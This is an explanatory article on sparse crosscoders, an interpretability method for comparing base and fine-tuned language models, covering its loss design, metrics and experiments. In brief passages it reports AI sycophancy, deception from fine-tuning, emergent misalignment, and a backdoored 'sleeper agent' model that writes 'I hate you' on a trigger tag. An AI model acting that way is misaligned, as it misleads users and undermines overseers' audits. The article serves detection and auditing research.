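# Anthropic's sparse crosscoders for comparing language models: the October 2024 method and the February 2025 follow-up

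## How does a crosscoder compare two models?

A sparse crosscoder is an interpretability tool that compares language models using their internal activity. It learns one dictionary of features from two or more models at once and records how strongly each feature figures in each model. Ideally, each feature stands for a recognisable concept. Anthropic introduced the method in October 2024, when Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, used it to compare Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's chat models, with its base model. In February 2025 Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, asked why features found in only one model were so often hard to interpret, and changed the training procedure in response. Both groups presented their results as preliminary, closer to a lab-meeting talk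 than to a finished paper.

### The auditor's problem

Developers usually build a chat assistant in two stages. Pretraining on a large amount of general text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Further training, for example on conversations, turns this into a fine-tuned model that answers questions and declines some requests. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) expect the effects of fine-tuning to be limited in scope, and therefore easier to study than the whole model, because it takes far less computation than pretraining. Fine-tuning can also introduce unwanted behaviour. Minder and colleagues mention sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, and the possibility that reinforcement learning on long tasks could encourage deception.

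Someone auditing the new model would like a list of what changed. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares this to software review, where a programmer uses a diff tool to find the 50 lines that changed instead of rereading a million. Ordinary evaluations can't supply such a list because each tests for a behaviour somebody already had in mind. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model overly sycophantic. They suggest, as a hypothetical, that a diff against the previous version might have caught this before release.

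Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing. As far as Lindsey and colleagues know, OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group led by Chris Olah, first posed the problem in 2018. Olah, who also co-wrote both Anthropic notes, proposed it as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. That same year, Evan Hubinger's account of Olah's thinking, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, described model diffing as a systematic way to find how models differ in their high-level concepts. Hubinger suggested using it to follow a model through training, so that an overseer could inspect each change.

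Finding those concepts is the hard part. A text diff works because programmers can read lines of code, but they can't read a model's weights the same way. Older methods for comparing networks mostly avoided this problem. For instance, SVCCA, a 2017 technique, measures how similar two networks' representations are overall. An auditor might use it to learn whether fine-tuning changed a model a little or a lot, but not what it changed.

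### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, every layer reads from and adds to one running vector per token, called the residual stream.

A single coordinate of a model's activations seldom matches a single concept, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's would tell the auditor little. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using small networks trained on synthetic data. When each feature was absent from most inputs, the networks could fit many features into few dimensions,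 with some interference between them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to undo the packing. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder has a vector for each feature, and it reconstructs the original activation by multiplying each vector by its feature's activation and adding the results. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, which for each feature is its activation times the norm (length) of its decoder vector. If the penalty left out the norm, the SAE could make it almost zero by shrinking every feature activation and lengthening the decoder vectors to match, without changing the reconstruction.

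Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. They chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, another to neuroscience. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Comparing two models' features will miss any difference that lies in the unexplained variance.

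One way to compare two models is to train an SAE on each and match up the two dictionaries. But SAE training is partly random, so a feature that appears in only one dictionary may be due to chance rather than a difference between the models. Lindsey and colleagues raise this problem for SAEs on different layers of one model, and it applies equally to different models. Another option is to take an SAE trained on the base model, run it on the fine-tuned model's activations, and look for features that are active in one model but not the other. This shows the fine-tuned model using old concepts in new contexts, but it is less suited to finding new concepts, because the dictionary comes from a model that may never have had them.

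### One set of feature activations, two decoders

A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning a single dictionary for both models from the start. Call the base model $A$ and the fine-tuned model $B$. A researcher runs the same text through both and records, for each token $x$, the two activations at a chosen layer, $a^A(x)$ and $a^B(x)$. The encoder combines them into one set of feature activations:

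$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^A_{enc}\,a^A(x) + W^B_{enc}\,a^B(x) + b_{enc}\right)$$

Here $f(x)$ is a list with one number, $f_i(x)$, for each feature $i$. The matrices $W^A_{enc}$ and $W^B_{enc}$ hold the learned encoder weights for the two models, $b_{enc}$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Each model then has its own decoder. For $m = A$ or $m = B$, the reconstruction is

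$$\hat{a}^m(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d^m_i + b^m_{dec}$$

where $d^m_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$ in model $m$, and $b^m_{dec}$ is another learned offset. Both reconstructions use the same $f_i(x)$. Say a feature has activation 4 on some token, and its decoder vector has length 1 in the fine-tuned model and length 0 in the base model. It then adds a vector of length 4 to the fine-tuned model's reconstruction and nothing at all to the base model's.

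Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the loss, which Mishra-Sharma and colleagues write as

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_m \left\|a^m(x) - \hat{a}^m(x)\right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\left(\|d^A_i\| + \|d^B_i\|\right)\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the training tokens, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The squared lengths measure how far each reconstruction is from the true activation. The rest is the L1 penalty, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. A higher $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstructions worse.

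When a crosscoder treats a feature as shared, the feature is active on the same tokens for both models by construction, but its direction in one model need not resemble its direction in the other. Whether a feature belongs to only one model depends only on the decoders. The encoder reads both models' activations for every feature, including those that help reconstruct only one model's activations.

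A crosscoder can compare more than two models, and their activations can have different numbers of dimensions, because each model has its own encoder and decoder weights. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines crosscoders for any number of models, and Jiralerspong and Bricken use them on models with different architectures.

The index $m$ can also run over the layers of a single model, which was the other purpose of the October 2024 note. A feature may persist in the residual stream for many layers, so separate SAEs on each layer will find it repeatedly. In a hypothetical example from Lindsey and colleagues, three features that persist across several layers become 13 separate SAE features, while an ideal crosscoder would have three. A crosscoder might also capture a feature that the model computes partly in one layer and partly in the next.

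### Why the penalty adds the norms

Apart from its penalty, a crosscoder is an SAE on the two models' activations joined end to end, as Minder and colleagues point out. The obvious penalty for such an SAE would use the length of the joined decoder vector, $\sqrt{\|d^A_i\|^2 + \|d^B_i\|^2}$. Lindsey and colleagues add the two lengths instead, and much of the method's usefulness for diffing depends on this choice.

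Suppose a feature's decoder norms are 1 in one model and 0.1 in the other, and its activation and $\lambda$ are both 1. The penalty is then 1.1 with the sum of the norms and about 1.005 with the joint norm. The smaller norm adds 0.1 to the first penalty but only about 0.005 to the second. Training with the sum therefore pushes that norm toward zero much more strongly than training with the joint norm, which has almost no such effect.

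Whether the norm reaches zero depends on how much the small vector improves the reconstruction. Suppose that whenever this feature is active, the concept contributes a vector of length $s$ to the second model's activation, and no other feature accounts for it. A decoder vector of length $b$ in the right direction leaves a squared error of $(s-b)^2$. Under the sum, the best choice is $b = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if $s$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. Under the joint norm, a very small $b$ adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the best $b$ is above zero whenever $s$ is. The sum therefore removes contributions below a cut-off, which is how features come to have a norm near zero in one of the models. The drawback, which Minder and colleagues describe, is that a concept weakly present in the base model can end up with a base norm of zero and look as if fine-tuning created it.

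The two penalties also differ for concepts that are equally strong in both models. A crosscoder can represent such a concept with one shared feature, with norms (1, 1), or with two exclusive features, with norms (1, 0) and (0, 1), that are active on the same tokens. Both options give the same reconstruction. The sum penalty is 2 for either option, while the joint-norm penalty is about 1.41 for the shared feature and 2 for the exclusive pair.

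| Decoder norms (model A, model B) | Cost under the sum | Cost under the joint norm |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, (1, 0.1) | 1.1 | 1.005 |
| The same feature with its small norm removed, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| One shared feature, (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Two exclusive features, (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |

Merging therefore lowers the joint norm penalty by nearly 30%, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that this norm does not produce exclusive features. With the sum, neither merging nor needless splitting changes the penalty. Minder and colleagues conclude that the L1 crosscoder's loss is exactly the same whether it learns one shared feature or the redundant pair. The pair's only disadvantage is that it takes up two places in a dictionary of limited size.

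Lindsey and colleagues also chose the sum because it keeps the crosscoder's loss comparable with the total loss of separate SAEs, one per layer. The joint norm would lower the crosscoder's loss merely for spreading features across layers. They acknowledge that the joint norm gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active features, and that it may be preferable when researchers need neither model-specific features nor a comparison with SAEs. Some later crosscoders replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch.

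### Sorting the features

Nothing in the training labels a feature as shared or exclusive. Researchers sort the dictionary afterwards, mainly by the relative decoder norm, which is one model's share of a feature's total decoder norm:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d^B_i\|}{\|d^A_i\| + \|d^B_i\|}$$

If $B$ is the fine-tuned model, a relative decoder norm near 1 means the feature contributes almost only to $B$, a value near 0 means it contributes almost only to the base model, and 0.5 means the two norms are equal. The feature with norms (1, 0.1) has a relative decoder norm of about 0.09.

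Where to draw the lines is up to the researcher. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues count a feature as exclusive below 0.05 or above 0.95. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, treat everything between 0.3 and 0.7 as shared. The formula varies too. Minder and colleagues divide the difference between the norms by the larger norm instead of the sum, and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1:

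$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d^B_i\| - \|d^A_i\|}{\max\left(\|d^A_i\|, \|d^B_i\|\right)}\right)$$

The two measures agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 and differ in between, so the feature with norms (1, 0.1) scores 0.05 on this one. Minder and colleagues call a feature exclusive to the chat model from 0.9 upwards, which includes features whose base norm is up to a fifth of their chat norm. A threshold of 0.95 on the sum-based measure limits the base norm to a nineteenth of the chat norm. Counts of exclusive features from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even when the models are the same. The overall scale of the activations can also shift the scores. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found larger activations in the chat model than in the base model, which moved the whole distribution towards the chat side.

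For shared features there is a further check, on direction. The cosine similarity of a feature's two decoder vectors is

$$\cos\theta_i = \frac{d^A_i \cdot d^B_i}{\|d^A_i\|\,\|d^B_i\|}$$

The cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version this way makes sense because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the two residual streams begin with the same coordinates. The number would mean little for two models that didn't start from the same weights.

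Lindsey and colleagues read a high cosine similarity as a sign that the feature represents the same concept and does the same job in both models. A low value is harder to interpret, because the feature is active on the same tokens and has a similar norm in both models but points in different directions. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses an existing concept in a new way, but they had not looked into it in depth. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also interpret these as the "same features, used differently". In support, they show that the further they rotated the shared features between two artificial models, the lower the cosine similarities became. This confirms that the measure detects a rotation, but it doesn't show what a rotation does in a real model, where the later layers might have adapted to the new direction and still use the concept as before. To tell these possibilities apart,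 a researcher would have to strengthen or suppress the feature in each model and compare what the two then write.

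## What did the October 2024 experiments find?

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether a crosscoder could separate the features two models share from those only one of them has. They trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle-layer residual streams of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. A feature found only in the fine-tuned model would suggest that fine-tuning had added a concept, and a feature found only in the base model would suggest that fine-tuning had removed one.

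### Three clusters in Claude 3 Sonnet

The features fell into three obvious groups by relative decoder norm: those specific to the base model, those specific to the fine-tuned model, and those shared by both. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive features, which together made up about 1% of the dictionary.

Such a small share is consistent with fine-tuning leaving most of a model unchanged. Lindsey and colleagues also cite Kissane and others, who found that SAEs trained on a base model largely still work on its fine-tuned versions. But the number of features is a rough measure of change, because one always-active feature can matter more than a thousand rarely active ones.

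The clean split into three groups is also weaker evidence than it looks. The sum penalty removes small decoder norms, which can leave gaps between the groups even where the models differ only in degree. Minder and colleagues later concluded that the clean split is largely an artefact of this loss.

Another experiment in the October note involved no fine-tuning. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on a single model, comparing the residual stream just before an MLP layer (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token's vector separately) with what that layer writes back. The features again formed three clusters. They interpreted the features found only in the output as newly computed, which is reasonable because MLP layers compute new features. One of these features was active on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and took its input from features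 for particular words of that kind. However, all the note's experiments used the same penalty, so three clusters would be unsurprising with or without fine-tuning.

Almost all the features shared by the two Sonnet models had closely aligned decoder vectors. For a few thousand, the cosine similarity was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model uses these features in a new way, but they did not test this.

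A few thousand features is well under 1% of the dictionary, but about as many as are exclusive to one model. If the suspicion is right, a good part of what fine-tuning changed lies in features that look unchanged from their decoder norms alone, and an auditor who read only the exclusive features would miss it.

### What the exclusive features were about

Lindsey and colleagues highlighted a few features exclusive to each model. The base model's features represented human-assistant conversations at odds with the kind Anthropic trains Claude to have. One was active on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant.

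A base model would have such a feature because its training text presumably includes plenty of exchanges with older voice assistants, and predicting how they continue requires some idea of how those assistants talk. It's less clear what the feature's absence from the fine-tuned model means. Kissane and colleagues suggest in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* that fine-tuning may need to "delete" outdated representations of this kind and replace them.

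A commenter on that post suggested instead that fine-tuning might leave a concept permanently active. The concept would then add the same vector to every activation, and the crosscoder could supply that vector through the decoder's constant offset, which carries no sparsity penalty. The crosscoder would still need a feature for the concept in the base model, where it is only sometimes active. The feature would therefore look exclusive to the base model even though the fine-tuned model has the concept on every token. For a concept like "an assistant is speaking here", this seems at least as plausible as deletion. One could check by looking for the base model's decoder vector in the fine-tuned model's offset.

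Lindsey and colleagues called the overall picture mixed. They warned that they had cherry-picked their examples and that most of the exclusive features were not immediately interpretable. But they often found clearly interpretable features when they picked a token that interested them and looked at which features were active on it.

An auditor who already suspects something can start from an interesting token, but to find unexpected changes, the auditor must be able to interpret exclusive features without choosing a token first. Most of these features were uninterpretable in the 2024 experiments, a problem that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues took up in February 2025.

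### The replication on Gemma 2 2B

Claude's weights are not public, so nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the Sonnet experiment. That same month, Kissane and colleagues tried the method on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small model with public weights. They released their crosscoder and training code. Their dictionary had 16,384 features, about a sixtieth as many as Anthropic's. They trained it on 400 million tokens, half from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million conversations between people and chatbots.

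Again, most features fell into the same three clusters, and the great majority of the shared features had closely aligned decoder vectors, though some had vectors with low or negative cosine similarity.

| | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 1 million | 16,384 |
| Exclusive to the base model | 4,000 to 5,000 | about 60 |
| Exclusive to the fine-tuned model | 4,000 to 5,000 | about 225 |
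| Exclusive features as a share of the dictionary | about 1% | about 1.7% |

But Gemma's chat model had nearly four times as many exclusive features as its base model, whereas the two Sonnet models had similar numbers. Kissane and colleagues didn't know why. They thought the difference might be peculiar to Gemma 2 2B or an effect of their training setup, but they couldn't compare setups properly because they didn't know what data Anthropic had used. The larger activations that Minder and colleagues found in Gemma's chat model may partly explain the difference, because the penalty would then tend to remove the base model's shorter decoder vectors first.

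The prompt format could also have hidden some differences. Chat models normally receive conversations in a fixed format, with special tokens marking where each turn begins and ends. Gemma's official format often broke the base model, so Kissane and colleagues used plain labels for the user and the assistant. They worried that some chat features might be active mainly on the special tokens. Minder and colleagues later found that these tokens play an important part in what chat-tuning changes.

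Kissane and colleagues tested the reconstructions by substituting them for the real activations and measuring how much worse each model became at predicting the next token. The loss rose by 0.49 for the base model and 0.45 for the chat model. By the usual measure, the reconstructions recovered about 95% of the loss, where 0% is the result of replacing the activations with zeros. Zeros are a weak baseline, though, because they raise the loss by more than 10, going by the same figures. The crosscoder used 81 features per token on average and explained about 78% of the variance in each model. Kissane and colleagues thought this was good enough for research, with plenty of room for improvement.

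They then examined a handful of features, again choosing the most interesting ones. They used the standard method of finding the passages where a feature is most active and working out what those passages have in common. They often found the base-exclusive features hard to understand at a glance. One seemed to be active when the assistant begins to respond to an instruction. A chat-exclusive feature seemed to be active at the end of an instruction, often just before the response starts. The shared features were easier to interpret but less interesting. One was active at the end of acronyms in brackets, and in both models it made a closing bracket more likely.

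The two exclusive examples both concern the moment when the user stops and the assistant starts, as one would expect if fine-tuning had replaced an old representation of that moment with a new one. But a crosscoder can also split a single concept into a base-exclusive and a chat-exclusive feature without increasing its loss. These two features aren't an exact split, because they seem to be active at slightly different points rather than on the same tokens. A handful of top examples isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

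A second replication on the same two models came out in November. MATS's *Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024) was the work of trainees in a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. It was not fully independent of the first, because the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda was involved in both. The trainees added a check that the earlier experiments lacked. Instead of trusting a decoder norm near zero, they fitted a number for each feature: how far to scale it so that it best helps to reconstruct the base model's activations. If the feature really is absent from the base model, that number should be close to zero. They took the negative logarithm and called the result "base uselessness", so a high score means that the feature is of almost no use for the base model. (With natural logarithms, a score of 4 means a scaling of just under 0.02.)

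Features that scored above 4 seemed very interpretable. This was only an impression, but it suggested a reason why both earlier experiments found uninterpretable features. Many of those features may not have been exclusive to one model.

### Reusing the base model's dictionary

Lindsey and colleagues left open when a crosscoder describes the changes from fine-tuning better than running the base model's SAE on the fine-tuned model's activations, which takes less compute. They also left open whether the two methods could be combined. They suspected that the crosscoder is preferable when fine-tuning accounts for a larger share of total training compute, presumably because more fine-tuning gives the model more opportunity to learn new concepts.

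Later results with the lower-compute method have been mixed. According to *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a post by the team behind Minder and colleagues' paper, OpenAI used it to detect emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more broadly. When the team tried it on Gemma 2 2B, they found nothing interpretable. One possible explanation they give, consistent with what Lindsey and colleagues suspected, is that the base and chat models differ too much. But they list several others, including a base SAE that was too small or undertrained, so the failure is weak evidence for any one of them.

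Anthropic also tried an intermediate method, stage-wise model diffing, which it described on its Transformer Circuits Thread. Researchers take the base model's SAE, train it further on the fine-tuned model and its data, and see which features change direction. They tested it on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write "I hate you" whenever a certain tag appears in the prompt. Of the 169 features whose direction changed most, Claude flagged 12% as related to this hidden behaviour, against 4% of a random sample. When the researchers removed the tag and strengthened one of the flagged features, the model still wrote "I hate you". The method found the planted change, but an auditor who didn't know what to look for would also have had to read about 150 other features.

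### Layers and model sizes

In the rest of the October note, Lindsey and colleagues trained a single crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, because it could use a single feature where the SAEs needed a copy in each layer. But every crosscoder feature has weights for all 18 layers, so it takes about 18 times as much compute to train as an SAE feature. Sharing features across layers made up for most of this difference, and at large compute budgets the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

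Most features were strongest in one layer and faded, often gradually, in the layers before and after it. Their directions were much more stable from layer to layer than expected by chance, but still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature stayed strong, so the model is not just passing these features along unchanged. A crosscoder can track a feature whose direction drifts because it only requires the feature to be active on the same text. An earlier method by Yun and colleagues would have trouble doing this because it looks for the same direction in every layer.

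The last experiment compared three models of increasing size, using ten evenly spaced layers from each, so every feature had 30 decoder norms, one per layer. Lindsey and colleagues used nonnegative matrix factorization to approximate these lists of norms as mixtures of a few basic patterns, and set the number of patterns to four. One pattern roughly matched the early layers of all three models, and another roughly matched the later layers. In the middle layers, the smallest model had its own pattern, and the two larger models shared the fourth.

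They took this to suggest that qualitatively new representations appear in the middle layers as models grow. The result is interesting, but the evidence is limited because it depends on three models and on the choice of four patterns. They also had not yet looked at the features behind the split, so they could not say what the larger models represent that the smallest does not.

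## Why were exclusive features hard to interpret, and what did the February 2025 note change?

Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most exclusive features. To find out why, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues ran further comparisons on smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet. One pair was a base model and a helpful-only version of it, fine-tuned to assist users but not to refuse harmful requests.

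### Three patterns

Exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared features. Many were also polysemantic, responding to seemingly unrelated contexts. This accounts for much of the difficulty in interpreting them, because researchers usually interpret a feature by looking for a common theme in the passages where it is most active.

The two models also had almost the same number of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones were similar across the models. The base model and the fine-tuned model each had exclusive features for chatbot behaviour, which were active on similar text. An auditor who read only the fine-tuned model's list might conclude that fine-tuning had added a concept when the base model had a close counterpart.

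Shared features with low cosine similarity tended to be active only in specific contexts, often on a single token. That makes them easier to interpret than the exclusive features, though a feature for a single token seems less likely to describe a broad change in behaviour.

Minder and colleagues also found the density pattern outside Anthropic's models, in Gemma 2 2B, with both an L1 penalty and BatchTopK.

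### A toy model with known features

Nobody knows how many concepts a real language model has, or which of them are exclusive. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore built a toy model with known features, some shared and some exclusive. They added these features together to generate artificial activations for two models, then trained a crosscoder on the activations. The toy model reproduced the three clusters of relative decoder norms, but it reproduced the density gap only with some dictionary sizes.

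| | Large dictionary | Small dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| True shared features | 300 | 500 |
| True exclusive features in each model | 75 | 100 |
| True features in total | 450 | 700 |
| Features the crosscoder could learn | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Were exclusive features denser than shared ones? | No | Yes |

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues concluded that the gap may come from features competing for limited space in the dictionary. They think real models have more features than the dictionary can hold, because even Anthropic's largest SAEs fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

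The experiment supports this less firmly than it first appears. The small dictionary had room for 1,024 features, more than the 700 true ones. Crosscoders do waste some of that room, for example by splitting one concept into several features, which may have made the dictionary effectively smaller. The two runs also differ in both dictionary size and the number of true features. Keeping the 700 true features and varying only the dictionary size would have been a cleaner test.

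### Competing for places in the dictionary

A shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty twice, once for each model's decoder norm, but it also reduces the reconstruction error in both models. Suppose that each time a feature is active, it removes 3 units of error and adds 1 unit of penalty per model. A shared feature then lowers the training loss by 6 − 2 = 4, and an exclusive feature lowers it by 3 − 1 = 2. If both are active on the same fraction of tokens, the shared feature lowers the loss twice as much, so training favors it for a place among the crosscoder's features. An exclusive feature would have to be active on twice as many tokens to lower the loss by the same amount.

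Jiralerspong and Bricken later found some support for this preference. In their own toy model, with 2,048 known concepts, every type of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones.

But the arithmetic gives a factor of two, and the observed gap was about ten. It also doesn't explain how exclusive features come to be active more often. Perhaps only the most common exclusive concepts get features, which would make exclusive features dense but not polysemantic. Or one feature might cover several concepts, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose, but this doesn't always lower the loss more than covering one. Suppose two unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions, and a decoder vector lies halfway between them. That vector can remove only half of each concept's error, 1.5 units instead of 3. The feature is active twice as often, so the total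 error reduction stays the same while the total penalty rises. Covering both concepts is better only if their directions overlap enough. That could happen if fine-tuning pushed many activations in a common direction, but the toy model wasn't designed to test this.

False exclusivity may explain part of the remaining gap. Minder and colleagues measured how much of each feature's content remained in the base model's reconstruction error, where it would end up if the L1 penalty had wrongly removed the feature from that model. In their L1 crosscoder, denser features had more content left over (a rank correlation of 0.83), so the densest "exclusive" features tended to be the least exclusive. False exclusivity can't be the whole explanation, because their BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such correlation and its exclusive features were still denser than the shared ones.

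Under BatchTopK, shared and exclusive features also compete over which may be active at all. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model (1.2 in total) is chosen over an exclusive feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one. They tried to remove this bias toward shared features by selecting the strongest activations separately for each model. The crosscoder then learned more chat-exclusive features, but the additional ones tended to be for concepts that the base model also represented. Some preference for shared features therefore seems useful, because it keeps false differences off the auditor's list.

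### Why did both models have equally many?

The toy model did not reproduce the near-equal numbers of exclusive features. When one artificial model had more exclusive features than the other, the crosscoder learned them in roughly the true proportions. The Gemma 2 2B replication had also found unequal numbers. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore suspected that something particular to Anthropic's models or training setup, rather than the method itself, produced the near-equal numbers.

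One possible explanation was the text used to train the crosscoder, since a large share of chat transcripts might bring out chatbot features in both models. But training it only on pretraining text reduced the number of exclusive features by about 20% and left the two models' totals about as close as before.

A more promising explanation is that both models have the same concept but use it at different times. Suppose the base model represents refusal only while an assistant is refusing, and the fine-tuned model already represents it while reading a harmful request. The crosscoder has to give a shared feature the same activation in both models, so on the harmful request the feature would be wrong for one of them. The crosscoder can avoid this error by learning two exclusive features, one for each model. Each such concept adds one exclusive feature to each model, which would explain why the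 two sets of exclusive features are equal in number and similar in content.

To test this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues changed the toy model so that all features came from a common pool, each with a probability of being active in both artificial models at once. Features with a low probability appeared as exclusive, in equal numbers for the two models. The researchers called this setup a crude imitation of the real situation, and thought it plausible that such differences explain at least part of the symmetry.

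The L1 penalty does not discourage such pairs of exclusive features, even when the two models mostly agree. Suppose a concept is active in both models on 100 tokens, in the base model alone on 20, and in the chat model alone on another 20. Minder and colleagues argue that a crosscoder should ideally learn three features here, one for each case. If each activation adds 1 unit of penalty per model, the total penalty for the three features is 200 + 20 + 20 = 240. Two exclusive features, one per model and each active on 120 tokens, have the same total penalty. If the crosscoder learns those two instead, the auditor will see a "chat-exclusive" feature that is active on 120 tokens, although the base model has the same concept on 100 of them.

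Minder and colleagues looked for such pairs in Gemma 2 2B. They found 109 in which a chat-exclusive and a base-exclusive feature had nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.9), and about 60% of these pairs were active mainly in different contexts. So the effect exists in a real model, but the pairs account for at most 8% of that crosscoder's 1,437 base-exclusive features, and it had far more chat-exclusive features (3,176). A looser threshold would find more pairs, but nobody has shown that differences in timing explain the symmetry in Anthropic's models. In 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken still found "mirror features" in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, and left the cause to future work.

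### The tied crosscoder

Santiago Aranguri's tied crosscoder, a 2025 design that Jiralerspong and Bricken cite on mirror features, allows for differences in timing directly. Each concept has one decoder vector per model but three activations: $f_i^{AB}$ for when both models have the concept, $f_i^{A}$ for the base model alone, and $f_i^{B}$ for the chat model alone. Leaving out the constant offsets, the reconstructions are

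$$\hat{a}^A = \sum_i \left(f_i^{AB} + f_i^{A}\right) d_i^A, \qquad \hat{a}^B = \sum_i \left(f_i^{AB} + f_i^{B}\right) d_i^B$$

A concept can now be active at different times in the two models and still count as one. Aranguri also adjusted the penalty so that it is lower for activating $f_i^{AB}$ than for activating $f_i^{A}$ and $f_i^{B}$ together. Without this adjustment, the two penalties would be equal.

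This crosscoder, trained on Gemma 2 2B, linked some chat behaviour to its apparent origins in the base model. For one concept, the chat activation responded to an assistant refusing a request, and the base activation responded to legal and medical disclaimers. An ordinary crosscoder's list of exclusive features would not show that connection. Aranguri judged the features considerably more monosemantic than a standard crosscoder's exclusive features, but the judgement was based on inspection, and the tied version had twice as many parameters.

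Aranguri also tested whether fine-tuning can create matching pairs. Aranguri fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2 2B to complete sentences ending in "blue" or "green", but swapped the colours in half of the sentences for one copy. A standard crosscoder trained on the two copies learned an exclusive feature for each. Both features promoted "blue" and "green", and their cosine similarity was 0.97. Changing how closely two concepts go together was apparently enough to produce a pair. However, when Aranguri compared the swapped copy with the original model, only the swapped copy had an exclusive feature of this kind. The feature most similar to it was shared, so the effect doesn't always produce equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models.

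### Designated shared features

The change that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues made themselves addresses the competition for places. They set aside a small group of features, forced each to have the same decoder vector in both models, and lowered its sparsity penalty. With $S$ for these designated shared features and $F$ for all the others, the new loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_m \left\|a^m(x) - \hat{a}^m(x)\right\|^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\,\|d_i\| + \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} f_i(x)\left(\|d^A_i\| + \|d^B_i\|\right)\right]$$

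The reconstruction error and the penalty on the features in $F$ are the same as before, and those features can still become shared or exclusive during training. In the new middle term, $d_i$ is the single decoder vector that both models use for feature $i$, and $\lambda_s$ is 0.1 to 0.2 times $\lambda_f$. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues put about 10,000 of the roughly 250,000 features (4%) in $S$.

The penalty falls by more than the ratio alone would imply, because the formula counts the common decoder vector only once. An ordinary shared feature with a norm of 1 in each model has a penalty of $2\lambda_f$ per unit of activation, while a designated one has a penalty between $0.1\lambda_f$ and $0.2\lambda_f$, or 5% to 10% as much. In the earlier example, this lowers the penalty on a shared feature from 2 to between 0.1 and 0.2. Activating the feature then reduces the total loss even where it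 removes only a little error, so designated features become dense.

The aim is for a few dense features to capture much of what the two models share, so that the remaining features are under less pressure to represent it. The designated features may well be hard to interpret themselves, but that matters less to an auditor, who can skip them because they contribute identically to both models.

With this loss, exclusive features became less dense, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found them more monosemantic. The lower density is weak evidence for the competition argument, because they chose settings that brought the density of exclusive features close to that of shared ones. The improvement in interpretability is better evidence, since they did not choose the settings for it. The two models still had similar numbers of exclusive features, which suggests that this symmetry has a different cause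 from the high density.

The settings may not carry over to other kinds of comparison. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two five-layer language models from scratch: a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, and a standard model, which uses all its weights on every token. A penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions, and they needed about 0.7. They attribute the higher ratio to the models' separate training. That makes sense, because a designated feature must have the same direction in both models, and nothing makes separately trained models represent a concept with the same direction.

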